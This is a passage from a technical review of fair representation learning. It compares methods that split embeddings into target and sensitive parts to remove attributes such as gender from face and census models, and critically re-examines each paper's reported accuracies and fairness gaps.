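The penalty is zero when μ = m and σ = 1 for every face, in which case the number is pure noise. The penalty is 2.3 nats when σ = 0.5 and μ is two units away from m.

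This last loss is useful because its penalty on Z_T, averaged over all faces, is an upper bound on the information Z_T contains about the face, and so about gender. An adversary's loss gives only a lower bound. But the penalty is the same for all information, whether about the smile or gender. The bound is also loose in practice. According to the supplementary material, Sarhan and colleagues started λ_OD at 0.037 for the Adult census data. At that weight, lowering the target loss by one nat offsets the penalty for up to 27 nats of information in the embedding, while gender accounts for less than 0.7 nats.

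### Why orthogonal means don't imply independence

Orthogonal means in the priors constrain only where the embeddings lie on average, so the target embedding can still reveal the sensitive attribute. Suppose there are equally many women and men, and let g be 1 for women and −1 for men. If the target embedding is Z_T = (1 + g, 0) and the sensitive embedding is Z_S = (0, 1 + g), their averages are (1, 0) and (0, 1), which match the prior means. The two embeddings are also orthogonal for every person, but each reveals gender completely and determines the other.

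The encoder can also move the means apart without losing any information, by adding a constant to every target embedding. Sarhan and colleagues acknowledge that orthogonality doesn't enforce independence and say that another constraint, such as the entropy loss, is needed.

The entropy loss has its own weakness in this design. Roy and Boddeti train their adversary on the embedding they want to clean. But in Sarhan and colleagues' equations, the sensitive head learns to predict gender from Z_S, and the entropy loss applies it to Z_T. Suppose the second number in Z_S reveals gender, so the head learns to use only the second number of its input. If gender affects only the first number in Z_T, the head makes the same prediction for women and men. When that prediction is 50%, the entropy loss is at its minimum, even though the first number still reveals gender.

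According to the equations, the sensitive head is also trained to minimise the entropy loss. It could therefore learn to output 50% in the regions where target embeddings lie, which the separate prior means make easier to recognise. This reading fits the paper's finding that, on the Adult data, changing the weight of the entropy loss had little effect on how well gender could be recovered, while changing the weight of the priors had more. Checking whether gender has been removed requires training a new attacker on the target embedding.

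### What the new attacker found

Sarhan and colleagues ran that test on five datasets. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 contain small pictures of animals and objects, which Roy and Boddeti had turned into simulated privacy problems. On CIFAR-10, the target is whether the picture shows something living, and the attribute to hide is which of ten classes it belongs to. On CIFAR-100, the target is one of 20 broad classes, such as aquatic mammals, and the attribute is one of 100 narrow classes, such as beaver or whale. On Extended Yale B, a set of face photographs that Roy and Boddeti also used, the target is the person and the attribute is the direction of the light. The attribute is gender in the other two datasets, Adult and the German credit data, which classifies 1,000 bank customers as good or bad risks.

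The table gives accuracies in percent, before and after removal. The last column shows the accuracy of an attacker that always predicts the most common value.

| Dataset | Target, before | Target, after | Attacker, before | Attacker, after | Most common value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 97.75 | 97.25 | 23.4 | 19.1 | 10.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | 72.0 | 70.7 | 30.7 | 14.5 | 1.0 |
| Extended Yale B | 78.0 | 89.2 | 96.0 | 52.9 | 50.6 |
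| Adult | 85.0 | 85.2 | 84.0 | 68.3 | 67.0 |
| German | 87.0 | 77.0 | 80.0 | 71.0 | 69.0 |

No embedding that predicts the target well can hold attackers to 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10 or 1% on CIFAR-100, the scores Roy and Boddeti describe as ideal. The attackers seem to do far better than guessing, but some of their accuracy follows from the target label alone. CIFAR-10 has six living classes and four non-living ones, all of equal size. An attacker who knows only that a picture shows something living can always answer "cat" and be right one time in six. For non-living things, "ship" is right one time in four. The attacker's overall accuracy is then 0.6 × 1/6 + 0.4 × 1/4 = 20%. On CIFAR-100, each broad class contains five narrow ones, so a perfect broad label again allows 20%.

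The floor is slightly lower when the target prediction is imperfect. If an attacker guesses one narrow class for each predicted broad class, its accuracy is about a fifth of the target accuracy. After removal, this floor was 19.5% on CIFAR-10 and 14.1% on CIFAR-100, close to the attackers' actual scores of 19.1% and 14.5%. Before removal, the CIFAR-100 attacker scored 16 points above its floor. By this test, removal eliminated almost all the avoidable leakage.

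It's less clear that the second embedding is responsible for the results, because an ordinary adversarial network, trained to maximise the adversary's error, scored similarly in Sarhan and colleagues' comparison. Its target accuracy was 97.4% on CIFAR-10 and 70.4% on CIFAR-100, and the attackers reached 20.6% and 14.8%.

The Yale result looks better in the table than it should. The "before" figures come from a simple logistic regression, so the higher target accuracy doesn't show that removal helps. Comparing the attacker's 52.9% accuracy with 50.6% is also doubtful. The training set has 190 photographs of 38 people, apparently one for each person and light direction, so an attacker trained on it couldn't learn that one direction accounts for half of the test photographs. Random guessing among the five directions would be right only 20% of the time, so 52.9% may represent a lot of leakage.

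On Adult, the attacker's accuracy fell almost to that of always guessing the majority class, with no loss of target accuracy. On German, it fell nearly as far, but target accuracy dropped by ten points, to six points above the 71% that a constant answer would score. Sarhan and colleagues suggest that the cause may be the small dataset and a strong dependence between gender and credit rating. However, when they retrained the network with both heads but without the entropy loss or the priors, target accuracy on German was 74.3%, lower than with the full method. Much of the drop therefore probably comes from the rest of the design, which compresses each customer into two numbers.

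The ablation also tested whether each loss was needed. Using the entropy loss and the orthogonal priors together reduced leakage compared with the baseline. In most cases, either one alone was not noticeably better than two heads with no constraint. CIFAR-10 was an exception, where the orthogonal priors hid the classes better without the entropy loss.

Surprisingly, adding a second head without any constraint reduced leakage on three of the five datasets. Sarhan and colleagues conclude that making an auxiliary classifier learn the sensitive attribute hides some of it from the target classifier. But in their equations, the sensitive loss doesn't update the shared layers, so without the other two losses it can't affect the target embedding. Either the sensitive loss did update those layers in the experiment, or something else differed from the baseline, such as the random sampling of the embedding.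 The result is therefore weak evidence that attributes move out of one embedding merely because another is available.

### DebFace: four embeddings for one face

Many face recognition systems, which decide whether two photographs show the same person, make more errors for some groups than for others. Gong, Liu and Jain (2019), in *Jointly De-biasing Face Recognition and Demographic Attribute Estimation*, split the representation of a face into four embeddings of 512 numbers each, for identity, gender, age and race. They wanted to debias all four because a classifier used as an adversary can itself be biased. For example, if a race classifier works better on men than on women, training against it will remove race more thoroughly from men's embeddings.

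The DebFace network has a classifier for each embedding. The encoder also trains on a confusion loss, computed by applying each classifier to embeddings other than its own. But the gender classifier learns from the gender embedding, so it may fail to detect gender information that the identity embedding represents differently.

The factorization loss addresses part of that gap. In each batch, the method joins the four embeddings of each face into one row of 2,048 numbers. It then makes a second set of rows by shuffling the embeddings between faces, so that a row may contain one person's identity embedding and another's gender embedding. Another classifier learns to distinguish real rows from shuffled ones. If the identity embeddings still reveal gender, many shuffled rows will contain a mismatch, such as a woman's identity embedding beside a man's gender embedding, which the classifier can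 learn to detect. The encoder is trained to bring this classifier's output to 50%. If even the best possible classifier could do no better than chance, the four embeddings would be mutually independent, with a total correlation of zero.

Complete removal is especially hard here because the target, a person's identity, determines the attribute. Anyone who can identify a person can look up their gender. The training data, a large collection of celebrity photographs, had no demographic labels, so Gong and colleagues used labels predicted by three other networks. They trained new attackers on the identity embedding and on the embedding of an ordinary network, BaseFace.

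| Attacker's accuracy (%) | Gender | Race | Age |
|---|---|---|---|
| BaseFace | 95.3 | 89.8 | 78.1 |
| DebFace identity embedding | 73.4 | 61.8 | 49.9 |

With two genders, four race categories and six age groups, the attackers still recovered a good deal.

Recognition accuracy fell slightly on most benchmarks. On Labeled Faces in the Wild, a standard set of photographs, it fell from 99.4% to 99.0%. On the harder IJB-C benchmark, the share of matching pairs that the system accepted fell from 92.9% to 89.5% when the threshold let through 0.1% of non-matching pairs, but rose from 80.2% to 82.0% at the strictest threshold, which let through 0.001%. With less demographic information in the embedding, DebFace also more often mistook people of different races or ages for each other.

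Gong and colleagues measured bias as the standard deviation of verification performance across groups. Removing the protected attributes reduced it from 6.83 to 5.07 across all combinations of gender, age and race, and from 5.49 to 3.70 across race alone. Accuracy rose for groups with few photographs and fell somewhat for groups with many. Substantial differences between groups remained, which they attribute partly to other factors such as image quality.

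A second comparison is less favourable to DebFace than reported. On a racially balanced test set, the paper reports a standard deviation of 0.83 for DebFace and 0.93 for an earlier method. However, the four accuracies printed for the earlier method, from 94.68% to 96.27%, have a standard deviation of 0.63 by the same formula. All four are also higher than DebFace's, so on these figures the earlier method was both more accurate and more even.

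DebFace can also restore the gender and race information it removed, using a small extra network that combines the identity, gender and race embeddings into a new one. This combined embedding scored 99.5% on Labeled Faces in the Wild and matched or beat BaseFace at all three IJB-C thresholds. Users can choose it if they care more about accuracy than about bias.

### Two predictors and two adversaries

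Sarhan and colleagues' losses don't keep the target out of the sensitive embedding. When they plotted the CIFAR-10 embeddings, the sensitive one contained some information about living and non-living things. *Learning Private Representations through Entropy-based Adversarial Training* (Klein and Nabi, 2025) adds a loss to discourage this. Its encoder also produces a target embedding and a "residual" embedding for the attribute. One head predicts the target from the target embedding, and another predicts the attribute from the residual. Two adversaries do the reverse, with one trying to predict the attribute from the target embedding and the other trying to predict the target from the residual. The encoder is trained to make both adversaries' predictions uncertain.

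Giving the target embedding its own adversary could fix the weakness in the earlier design if the adversary learns to find the attribute there. The published objective doesn't show that it does, because it rewards the adversary for departing from a uniform output, whether or not its predictions are correct. The accompanying text instead describes the adversaries as maximising entropy. Neither description involves the attribute's true labels. A new attacker is again needed to test whether the embedding still reveals the attribute.

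Their other change, focal entropy, is for attributes with many values, such as the identity of a celebrity. Ordinary entropy rewards confusion among all identities equally, which Klein and Nabi argue lets the encoder find shortcuts, such as swapping labels, that preserve the information. Focal entropy instead concentrates on the k identities most similar to the true one, which are the hardest to separate. The text describes dividing the probability equally between the similar and dissimilar groups, but the printed formula gives the similar group much more. With 100 classes and k = 5, each similar class gets 19%, or 95% in total, compared with 1% each under ordinary entropy. For training, they use a simpler version that maximises entropy within each group separately.

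On CIFAR-100 with k = 5, target accuracy was 82% and the attacker's accuracy was 16%. Guessing from the broad class alone gives about 16% at that target accuracy, so the attacker did essentially no better. With ordinary entropy in the same design, the attacker's accuracy was also 16%, but target accuracy was only 70%. Part of the lead over Sarhan and colleagues may come from the encoder, since their network reached only 72% with no removal.

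On CelebA, Klein and Nabi treated the person's identity as sensitive and the 40 yes-or-no labels as targets. Without an adversary, the attacker named the right person 75.1% of the time. Ordinary entropy reduced this to 6.1% and focal entropy to 0.7%, with target accuracy at 90% for both. An attacker with about twice the capacity did only slightly better, at 0.9%, which is still many times the 1-in-10,177 chance of a random guess being right. The embedding protected only identity, though. "Male" was one of the 40 targets, and a classifier predicted it from the target embedding with 95.8% accuracy.

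The fairness experiments, with gender as the attribute, provide little evidence about focal entropy. For Adult, German and Yale, Klein and Nabi set k to the number of attribute values, so every value counts as similar and focal entropy becomes ordinary entropy. Any improvement on those datasets must come from the rest of the design or from tuning.

Target accuracy there was 85% on Adult, 80% on German, and 90% on Yale, while the attacker's accuracy was 62%, 70%, and 20%. The Yale attacker did no better than a random guess among five directions. The Adult attacker did worse than always answering "man", which suggests that the attacker was poor or that the test set had a different mix of people. Some of the comparisons are also unreliable. Klein and Nabi's table lists Roy and Boddeti's method at 72% on the German target and 80% for the attacker, but Roy and Boddeti reported 86.3% and 72.7%.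 By Roy and Boddeti's figures, their older method was more accurate on the target and leaked only slightly more.

In a separate test on CelebA, the model predicted smiling with 98% accuracy and had a parity gap of 14 points between women and men. The actual rates of smiling differ by about 16 points between the two groups, so a model this accurate can't have a much smaller gap, and its target embedding can't be independent of gender.

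### Splitting without an adversary

Shkabrii, Beer and colleagues (2026), in *FairSplit*, keep the idea of a separate destination but learn which numbers belong there. The encoder produces one embedding, and a mask assigns each number either to a "Fair Space", which the classifier uses, or to a "Sensitive Space", which it doesn't. For each number, the mask compares V_y, the variance that remains within target classes, with V_s, the variance that remains within the groups of the protected attribute. It computes

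b = V_s / (V_y + V_s)

and assigns the number to the Fair Space if the running average of b is above 0.5. A number therefore qualifies when it separates the target classes better than it separates the groups. It may still separate the groups quite well. If the total variance is 4, V_y is 2 and V_s is 3, then b is 0.6 and the number goes to the Fair Space, although gender accounts for a quarter of its variance.

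A second loss is needed to remove information about the attribute from such numbers. It uses the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), which measures whether people with similar embeddings also tend to share the attribute. Similarity is scored by a function called a kernel, and with a suitable kernel, HSIC is zero exactly when the embedding and the attribute are independent. Training lowers HSIC for the Fair Space and raises it for the Sensitive Space. This loss doesn't require an adversary that keeps up with the encoder, and it can detect combinations that a linear adversary misses, such as the two coin flips.

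Shkabrii and colleagues also prove a bound for a linear classification head,

Δ ≤ c B √(K d) √HSIC,

where d is the number of dimensions in the Fair Space, K is the number of target classes, B is the largest weight in the head, and c depends on the sizes of the groups. Here Δ is the largest difference between two groups' average scores before the classifier makes a decision. Two groups can have the same average score and still receive positive predictions at different rates, so the bound doesn't cover demographic parity itself. It also uses a simpler, linear form of HSIC than the one in training.

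*FairNVT* (2026) replaces the sensitive part with random noise. It includes a proof that the result is independent of the attribute if the target part already is. Making the target part independent is difficult, and adding noise to the sensitive part doesn't help with that.

*Fair Contrastive Learning for Facial Attribute Classification* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2022) compares splitting and adversarial training more directly. It tests several methods on CelebA with the same encoder, including gradient reversal, which is adversarial, and a method that splits the embedding into target, sensitive and shared parts. Six of the tests pair one target (attractiveness, a big nose or bags under the eyes) with one sensitive attribute (gender or youth). Splitting gave a smaller equalized-odds gap than gradient reversal in four of these, and the two methods nearly tied in the other two. The largest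 difference was for attractiveness and gender, where the gap was 15.1 points with splitting and 24.9 with gradient reversal, at almost the same accuracy. Splitting was more accurate in three of the six tests and less accurate in the other three.

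## What is discarded at test time, and what is lost with it?

All of these designs discard part of the network before the model goes into use, and the consequences depend on which part it is.

Deleting an adversary doesn't change the encoder, so a face still gets the same 512 numbers. If gender could be predicted from those numbers at the end of training, it can still be predicted from them at test time.

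Dropping a whole sensitive embedding does remove information. In *On Disentangled and Locally Fair Representations*, Gurovich, Benaim and Wolf (2022) first train a small encoder to predict the attribute, and freeze it. They then train a second encoder against an adversary, while a decoder learns to rebuild the input from both embeddings. The first embedding is too small to hold much besides the attribute, so the second must supply everything else the decoder needs. At test time only the second encoder runs. Without the first embedding the decoder can't rebuild a person's record, but the predictions don't change, because the prediction head never received that embedding. The same is true of Sarhan and colleagues' two branches.

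Creager and colleagues' design removes attributes by dropping chosen dimensions of the embedding, so the attributes can be chosen after the encoder is trained. Each prediction head is then trained on the shortened embedding.

The encoder doesn't need attribute labels when it is in use, because it computes even the sensitive numbers from the photograph or record. Training and auditing do need them, since comparing error rates for women and men requires knowing each person's group. A lender that isn't allowed to collect race labels could therefore run such an encoder but couldn't audit it by race on its own customers.

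### A code with removable parts

Creager and colleagues call their design the Flexibly Fair VAE, or FFVAE. A variational autoencoder (VAE) consists of an encoder that compresses inputs and a decoder that rebuilds them, trained together. The embedding is a random draw from distributions that the encoder outputs, as in Sarhan and colleagues' network.

In FFVAE the embedding, or code, is [z, b]. The sensitive part b has one number for each protected attribute, and z holds everything else. Unlike z, b involves no random draw. Training maximises

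E[log p(x|z,b) + α log p(a|b)] − γ KL(q(z,b) ‖ q(z) Π q(b_j)) − KL(q(z,b|x) ‖ p(z,b)),

where x is the input, a is the list of attributes, and KL measures how far one distribution is from another.

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction of the input by the decoder. The second, with weight α, rewards accurate prediction of each attribute from its own b_j. This needs no extra classifier, because b_j is the log-odds of the attribute. If b₁ stands for gender and equals 2 for some face, the predicted probability that the face is a woman's is 0.88. The third term, with weight γ, penalises dependence between the parts of the code. The numbers within z may depend on each other, since nobody will want to delete them separately. The last term keeps the code close to a fixed prior distribution, as in any VAE. None of the terms uses the target label, so the encoder can be trained without specifying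 what will later be predicted.

The third term is the total correlation of z and the individual b_j, which measures how far the distribution of the encoder's codes is from one where each part has the same distribution but the parts are independent. Neither distribution has a convenient formula, but both are easy to sample from. As in DebFace, the method shuffles each part separately across a batch and trains a discriminator to tell real codes from shuffled ones. The discriminator's log-odds that a code is real, averaged over the real codes, estimate the total correlation.

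For example, suppose half the images show women, b₁ is 1 for women and 0 for men, and z is a copy of b₁. The real codes are then (1, 1) and (0, 0), each half of the time. After shuffling, all four combinations of 0 and 1 are equally common. The best discriminator gives (1, 1) a probability of 2/3 of being real, because it is twice as common among real codes as among shuffled ones. The log-odds are therefore log 2, or 0.69 nats, which equals the one bit of information that z contains about b₁. If z contained no information about b₁, the real and shuffled codes would have the same distribution and the log-odds would be zero.

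To aim for demographic parity between women and men, a user deletes b₁, or replaces it with independent noise to keep the code the same length. For a subgroup such as women over 60, the user deletes the dimensions for both gender and age. The total correlation covers all the parts jointly, so when it is zero, the remaining code is independent of the two deleted dimensions together as well as separately. With three attributes, the user can make any of seven deletions with the same trained encoder, whereas an ordinary adversarial encoder fixes the choice of attributes during training.

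Even when the parts are independent, deleting b₁ can leave information about the protected attribute in z. Suppose b₁ and z are independent coin flips and a person belongs to the protected group only when both are 1. The total correlation is zero, but deleting b₁ doesn't hide the group, because nobody with z = 0 belongs to it and half of those with z = 1 do. Deletion is guaranteed to work only if b₁ captures the attribute completely, which is why the objective also needs the α term.

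### Three audits

Creager and colleagues test a trained encoder by freezing it and training new classifiers on held-out data. In the fair classification audit, they delete the relevant dimensions, train a classifier to predict a new target from the rest, and measure its accuracy and parity gap. In the predictiveness audit, they train a classifier to predict an attribute from its b_j alone, and a low loss is good. In the disentanglement audit, they train an attacker to predict the attribute from everything except b_j, and a high loss is good.

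The first experiment used DSprites, a set of computer-generated 64-by-64-pixel images of white shapes on black. Shape, scale, rotation and position vary independently in the original set, but a modified version, DSpritesUnfair, makes shape correlate with horizontal position. The attributes were shape and scale, and the new target was horizontal position. Deleting only the dimension for scale, which doesn't correlate with position, gave every method high accuracy and a small parity gap. Deleting the dimension for shape from FFVAE almost eliminated the gap with very little loss of accuracy. Neither FFVAE without the total correlation term nor earlier VAEs trained without attribute labels narrowed the gap by more than about 5 percentage points. For those earlier VAEs, the deleted dimension was the one that correlated most with shape.

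Shape is partly predictable from position, so as a reference point for the disentanglement audit, Creager and colleagues measured how well a classifier could predict shape from the true values of the other factors. An attacker using the shortened code predicted shape less well than this classifier, and its performance fell further as α increased. If the attacker was good, the shortened code can't have contained those other factors in full. Some information about position was probably discarded along with the information about shape.

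The Communities and Crime dataset is a harder test. It has about 120 statistics on each of 1,994 US neighbourhoods. The protected attributes were the percentage of Black residents, their average income, and the percentage of residents who don't speak English well. The target was the violent crime rate. FFVAE was generally more accurate than the other methods at a given parity gap, but not for every combination of attributes. The three attributes correlate with each other, so the b_j can't all predict them perfectly and be independent.

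On the CelebA faces, the attributes were "Chubby", "Eyeglasses" and "Male", and the target was "Heavy Makeup", which correlates strongly with "Male". The discriminator didn't scale to this problem, so Creager and colleagues replaced it with a biased estimate of the total correlation, computed directly from each batch. They compared FFVAE with β-VAE, an earlier method that only strengthens the penalty for departing from the prior, on 15 groups and subgroups. Neither method was better on all of them. For men without glasses, FFVAE was more accurate at every parity gap, but for people who were neither chubby nor wearing glasses, none of its settings gave a small gap.

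A VAE's encoder can output either a random draw from its distribution or the distribution's mean. On CelebA, using the means made the classifiers more accurate but gave what Creager and colleagues call a "very unfavorable" parity gap. To see how this can happen, suppose one number in z has a mean of 0.1 for women and −0.1 for men, with a standard deviation of 1. If the groups are equal in size, an attacker who gets a random draw guesses the person's sex correctly only 54% of the time, while one who gets the mean is always right. The noise had helped hide the attribute, so discarding the noise at test time exposes it.

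### Information that serves both purposes

Deleting a sensitive part does little harm if it contains only the attribute. Park, Hwang and colleagues (2020), in *README*, checked this on CelebA by training classifiers on each part of FFVAE's code separately. The sensitive part predicted the label "Attractive" with 67.4% accuracy and the part to be kept with 62.7%, so the deletion removed the better predictor of the target. It also left some information about gender, since the kept part predicted gender with 69.1% accuracy, compared with 61.4% for always answering "woman".

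The comparison is somewhat unfair to FFVAE. Creager and colleagues used one sensitive number per attribute, but Park and colleagues split a 60-number code equally, so the sensitive part had 30 numbers and much more room for information about the target. FFVAE also trains without target labels, so nothing in its objective would move that information into z.

Still, some features help to predict both the target and the protected attribute. Lipstick, for example, helps to predict gender and may also help to predict how annotators rated a face's attractiveness. Leaving it in the target embedding makes the decisions less fair, while moving it to the sensitive embedding makes them less accurate. To address this, Park and colleagues' network, FD-VAE, adds a third part. Its code has 20 numbers for the target, 20 for the protected attribute, and 20 for information relevant to both.

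A total correlation penalty, again estimated by shuffling, pushes the three parts towards independence. A "decorrelation loss" then determines which information goes into each part. One classifier predicts the target from the target part, another predicts gender from the protected part, and the encoder trains to help both. Two adversaries do the reverse, predicting gender from the target part and the target from the protected part, and the encoder trains to defeat them. Information about lipstick would help an adversary if it were in either of these parts. The decoder still needs it to rebuild the face, so the loss is lowest when the encoder puts it in the shared part, which has no adversary.

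After this training, Park and colleagues freeze the encoder and discard the protected part. They then train one new layer against another adversary to remove gender from the shared part while keeping what predicts the target. The prediction head receives the sum of this layer's output and the target part. The new adversary receives only the layer's output, so it can't detect gender information that appears only when that output is combined with the target part.

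The table shows their results with gender as the protected attribute. The odds gap is the average of the differences between women and men in true positive rate and in true negative rate. All figures are percentages or percentage points.

| Target and method | True positive rate, women | True positive rate, men | Odds gap | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attractive, plain VAE | 81.5 | 54.3 | 28.7 | 70.6 |
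| Attractive, FFVAE | 73.4 | 54.9 | 17.5 | 62.7 |
| Attractive, FD-VAE | 67.6 | 66.2 | 4.9 | 64.1 |
| Wavy hair, plain VAE | 52.7 | 5.5 | 33.4 | 73.0 |
| Wavy hair, FFVAE | 25.7 | 4.5 | 15.4 | 67.7 |
| Wavy hair, FD-VAE | 17.2 | 3.8 | 8.9 | 66.1 |

For attractiveness, FD-VAE had a much smaller gap than FFVAE and was slightly more accurate. Compared with the plain VAE, it raised the true positive rate by 12 points for men and lowered it by 14 for women. The true negative rates for women and men still differed by 8.6 points, which the average gap obscures. Accuracy was 6.5 points below the plain VAE's, but the average of the four rates (true positive and true negative, for women and men) fell by only 1.8 points, from 65.3% to 63.5%. Most of the drop in accuracy therefore comes from no longer using the fact that annotators labelled women attractive more often than men.

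FD-VAE's result for wavy hair is much worse than its odds gap suggests. The plain VAE identified about half of the women with wavy hair and hardly any of the men. FD-VAE narrowed this difference mainly by missing most of the women too, and it identified even fewer of the men. The published rates imply that about 36% of the test faces have the label, so a model that always predicted "not wavy" would be right about 64% of the time and have no odds gap. FD-VAE was only two points more accurate than such a model.

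The result was similar on UTKFace, another set of face photographs, where the target was whether a person was under 35. FD-VAE cut the odds gap between women and men from 29.8 points to 2.9, but its accuracy was 54.1% on a balanced test set, where guessing gives 50% and the plain VAE scored 60.7%.

Park and colleagues also tested the parts of FD-VAE separately, with attractiveness as the target. Using the target part alone gave an odds gap of 2.1 points and 60.3% accuracy. Adding the shared part without cleaning it raised accuracy to 67.1% but widened the gap to 20.8 points, larger than FFVAE's. Cleaning the shared part first, as the full method does, gave a gap of 4.9 points and 64.1% accuracy. The shared part contains information about both attractiveness and gender, and it even predicted gender slightly better than the protected part did, with 68.9% accuracy against 67.3%.

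It's less clear that a network needs a shared part. A network trained with the decorrelation loss but only two parts had a gap of 5.7 points, and its accuracy was again 64.1%. Adding the shared part therefore narrowed the gap by less than one point and did not improve accuracy. Most of the improvement over FFVAE came from the adversaries. Adding only the two classifiers to FFVAE left the gap at 16.2 points, and adding the adversaries as well reduced it to 5.7.

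In 2021, Park, Hwang and colleagues published a revised version, *Learning Disentangled Representation for Fair Facial Attribute Classification via Fairness-aware Information Alignment*, which added two comparisons on attractiveness and gender. Giving FFVAE a target classifier raised its accuracy to 66.3% but left a gap of 17.2 points. Ordinary gradient reversal, with no second embedding, had 64.5% accuracy and a gap of 10.7 points. FD-VAE's gap was therefore about 6 points smaller than this simpler method's, at nearly the same accuracy. The size of the gap also depends on the setup, since the three-way split tested in *Fair Contrastive Learning for Facial Attribute Classification* left a much larger one.

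### Why both embeddings can't be complete

Tuning could not have fully removed this problem from a two-part code. Suppose the target embedding determines the target, the sensitive embedding determines the attribute, and the two embeddings are independent. Anything computed from one embedding is then independent of anything computed from the other, so the target must be independent of the attribute. If women smile more often than men, smiling and gender are not independent, so at least one of the three assumptions must fail.

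Funke, Vicol and colleagues (2021), in *Disentanglement and Generalization Under Correlation Shifts*, proved in general that if two attributes share any information, independent embeddings can't both be fully informative. Jang and Wang (2024), in *FADES*, make the same argument against earlier fairness methods, which train for both accurate prediction from each embedding and independence between them. They argue that this contradiction can also make training unstable.

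The size of the conflict depends on the data. If both embeddings are complete, they must share at least as much information as the target and the attribute share. For smiling and gender in the CelebA test set, this minimum is 0.018 bits, based on the counts given by Xu and colleagues, or about 2% of the information in the gender label. For attractiveness, it is roughly 0.1 bits, based on the rates implied by Park and colleagues' results. Even the smaller figure matters for parity, because it corresponds to the 16-percentage-point difference between women's and men's rates of smiling.

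Funke and colleagues show that enforcing independence can make estimates less accurate, using an example simple enough to solve exactly. Two quantities have a correlation of 0.8, and the model receives a slightly noisy measurement of each. Ordinary regression estimates the first quantity as 0.81 times its own measurement plus 0.14 times the other, using the correlation to compensate for noise, and explains 91.9% of the variance. If the two estimates must be independent, the best solution is 1.07 times the quantity's own measurement minus 0.46 times the other. The subtraction removes the correlation between the estimates, but the true quantities are correlated, so the estimates explain only 69.8% of the variance.

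### Asking for less independence

Funke and colleagues propose requiring independence only within groups that share a label. The target embedding must be independent of the gender embedding among smiling faces, among unsmiling faces, among women, and among men. The target embedding can then reveal as much about gender as the smile does, but no more. If the gender embedding determines gender, independence among smiling faces and among unsmiling faces also implies equalized odds, by the earlier argument for independence given the target.

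In the regression example, this rule gives each quantity a weight of 1 on its own measurement and 0 on the other. It explains 90.9% of the variance, almost as much as ordinary regression. When the correlation disappears in new data, it still explains 90.9%, while ordinary regression falls to 87.6%.

Training a network this way changes only the shuffling. Gender embeddings are exchanged only among the smiling faces in a batch, then separately among the faces with each other label value. The discriminator also receives the label value, and the encoder trains to make real and shuffled pairs indistinguishable. The method needs labels with separate categories, and it takes more computation as the number of attributes and values grows.

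The experiment used CelebA training images selected so that most men were smiling and most women weren't. The network was small, with ten numbers in its embedding. The table shows the percentage of faces in each group that the network got wrong on test images with the natural mix of gender and smiling.

| Training | Women, not smiling (common) | Men, smiling (common) | Women, smiling (rare) | Men, not smiling (rare) |
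|---|---|---|---|---|
| No independence penalty | 4 | 4 | 29 | 51 |
| Full independence | 23 | 28 | 12 | 31 |
| Independence within labels | 10 | 9 | 20 | 29 |

Without a penalty, the network relied on the correlation and failed on the combinations that were rare in training. Full independence helped on the rare combinations but produced six or seven times as many errors on the common ones. Independence within labels also helped on the rare combinations, and it added far fewer errors on the common ones. Averaged equally over the four groups, the error rates were 22% without a penalty, 23.5% with full independence and 17% with independence within labels.

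Jang and Wang's method, FADES, keeps the target and sensitive codes independent but adds a "sensitive relevant" code for information relevant to both the target and the attribute. It predicts the target from the target code and this shared code, and the attribute from the sensitive code and the shared code. The shared code can then carry the correlation between target and attribute. This code resembles FD-VAE's third part, except that FADES discards it at test time and gives the new classifier only the target code.

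The main penalty in FADES is on the information about the attribute in the predicted target once the shared code is fixed. To estimate this information, the method combines one face's shared code with the target codes of all the faces in the batch and averages the predictions. It then repeats this separately with women's and men's target codes. Suppose the batch has equal numbers of women and men, and the average predicted probability of a smile is 50% overall, 60% with women's target codes and 40% with men's. The entropy of the prediction is 1 bit before splitting by gender and 0.97 bits after. The difference of 0.03 bits is the information about gender that the target codes add, and training pushes it towards zero.

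The network could put everything into the shared code, leaving nothing in the target code for gender to affect. To prevent this, another penalty encourages uncertainty when only the shared code is known. On UTKFace, accuracy and fairness both improved as Jang and Wang raised the weight of this penalty to 0.5. Above 0.5, fairness got worse, perhaps because the penalty forced overlapping information back into the target and sensitive codes.

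They also examined the shared code by swapping it between faces and decoding the result. Replacing the sensitive and shared codes together added makeup to women's faces and moustaches to men's. Replacing the sensitive code alone did this much less. Discarding the shared code should therefore lose little information about smiling, which doesn't depend on makeup, but it could lose more about a target like attractiveness.

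*CAD-VAE* (Ma, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) uses the same arrangement of codes but adds two "opponent" classifiers. One tries to predict gender from the target code, the other tries to predict the target from the sensitive code, and the encoder is trained to make both uncertain. The paper describes this as directly minimising the conditional information, but the derivation has a gap, because the loss is a lower bound on that information and lowering a lower bound doesn't guarantee that the information itself falls. In practice the loss leaves out the shared code and pushes the target code to contain no information about gender at all.

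Their comparison on CelebA, with smiling as the target and gender as the attribute, gives these results in percent and percentage points.

| Method | Accuracy | Odds gap | Parity gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| FFVAE | 89.2 | 7.6 | 7.2 |
| FADES | 91.8 | 3.4 | 13.5 |
| CAD-VAE | 92.3 | 2.1 | 11.2 |

The newer methods are more accurate and closer to equalized odds, but further from demographic parity. This is expected, because their requirement is weaker and women smile much more often than men in this dataset. FFVAE is designed for parity, and reducing the parity difference to 7.2 points means making different kinds of errors for the two groups. Whether FFVAE or CAD-VAE did better depends on which kind of fairness the user wants.

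On the Adult census data, FFVAE did better than FADES by both measures of fairness. Jang and Wang report an odds gap of 6.3 points for FFVAE and 9.6 for FADES, and parity gaps of 9.2 and 16.2. But FFVAE was less accurate, at 80.2% against 84.5%.

Ma and colleagues also applied their method to CLIP, a large pretrained model that relates images to text, without changing CLIP's image encoder. On FACET, a benchmark for fairness in computer vision, average accuracy was 70.5%, compared with 65.5% for a linear classifier on the same CLIP embeddings. Accuracy for the worst group rose from 1.2% to 70.0%. Much of that increase reflects the linear classifier's poor accuracy for that group, but the result shows that the split can be added to an existing encoder without retraining it.

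FD-VAE, FADES and CAD-VAE all use target labels to train the encoder, because they have to determine which information the target and the protected attribute share. That information depends on the target. Makeup may be part of it when the target is attractiveness, but makeup has little to do with smiling. An encoder trained for one target therefore can't simply be reused for another, whereas FFVAE lets users wait until after training to choose both the target and the attributes to delete.

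## Does the attribute really leave the embedding?

An embedding can still contain the protected attribute even if the adversary does no better than chance at the end of training. Elazar and Goldberg showed this in 2018 by training new classifiers on the finished embeddings. These classifiers recovered race, gender and age that the adversary could no longer predict.

### A new attacker on a frozen encoder

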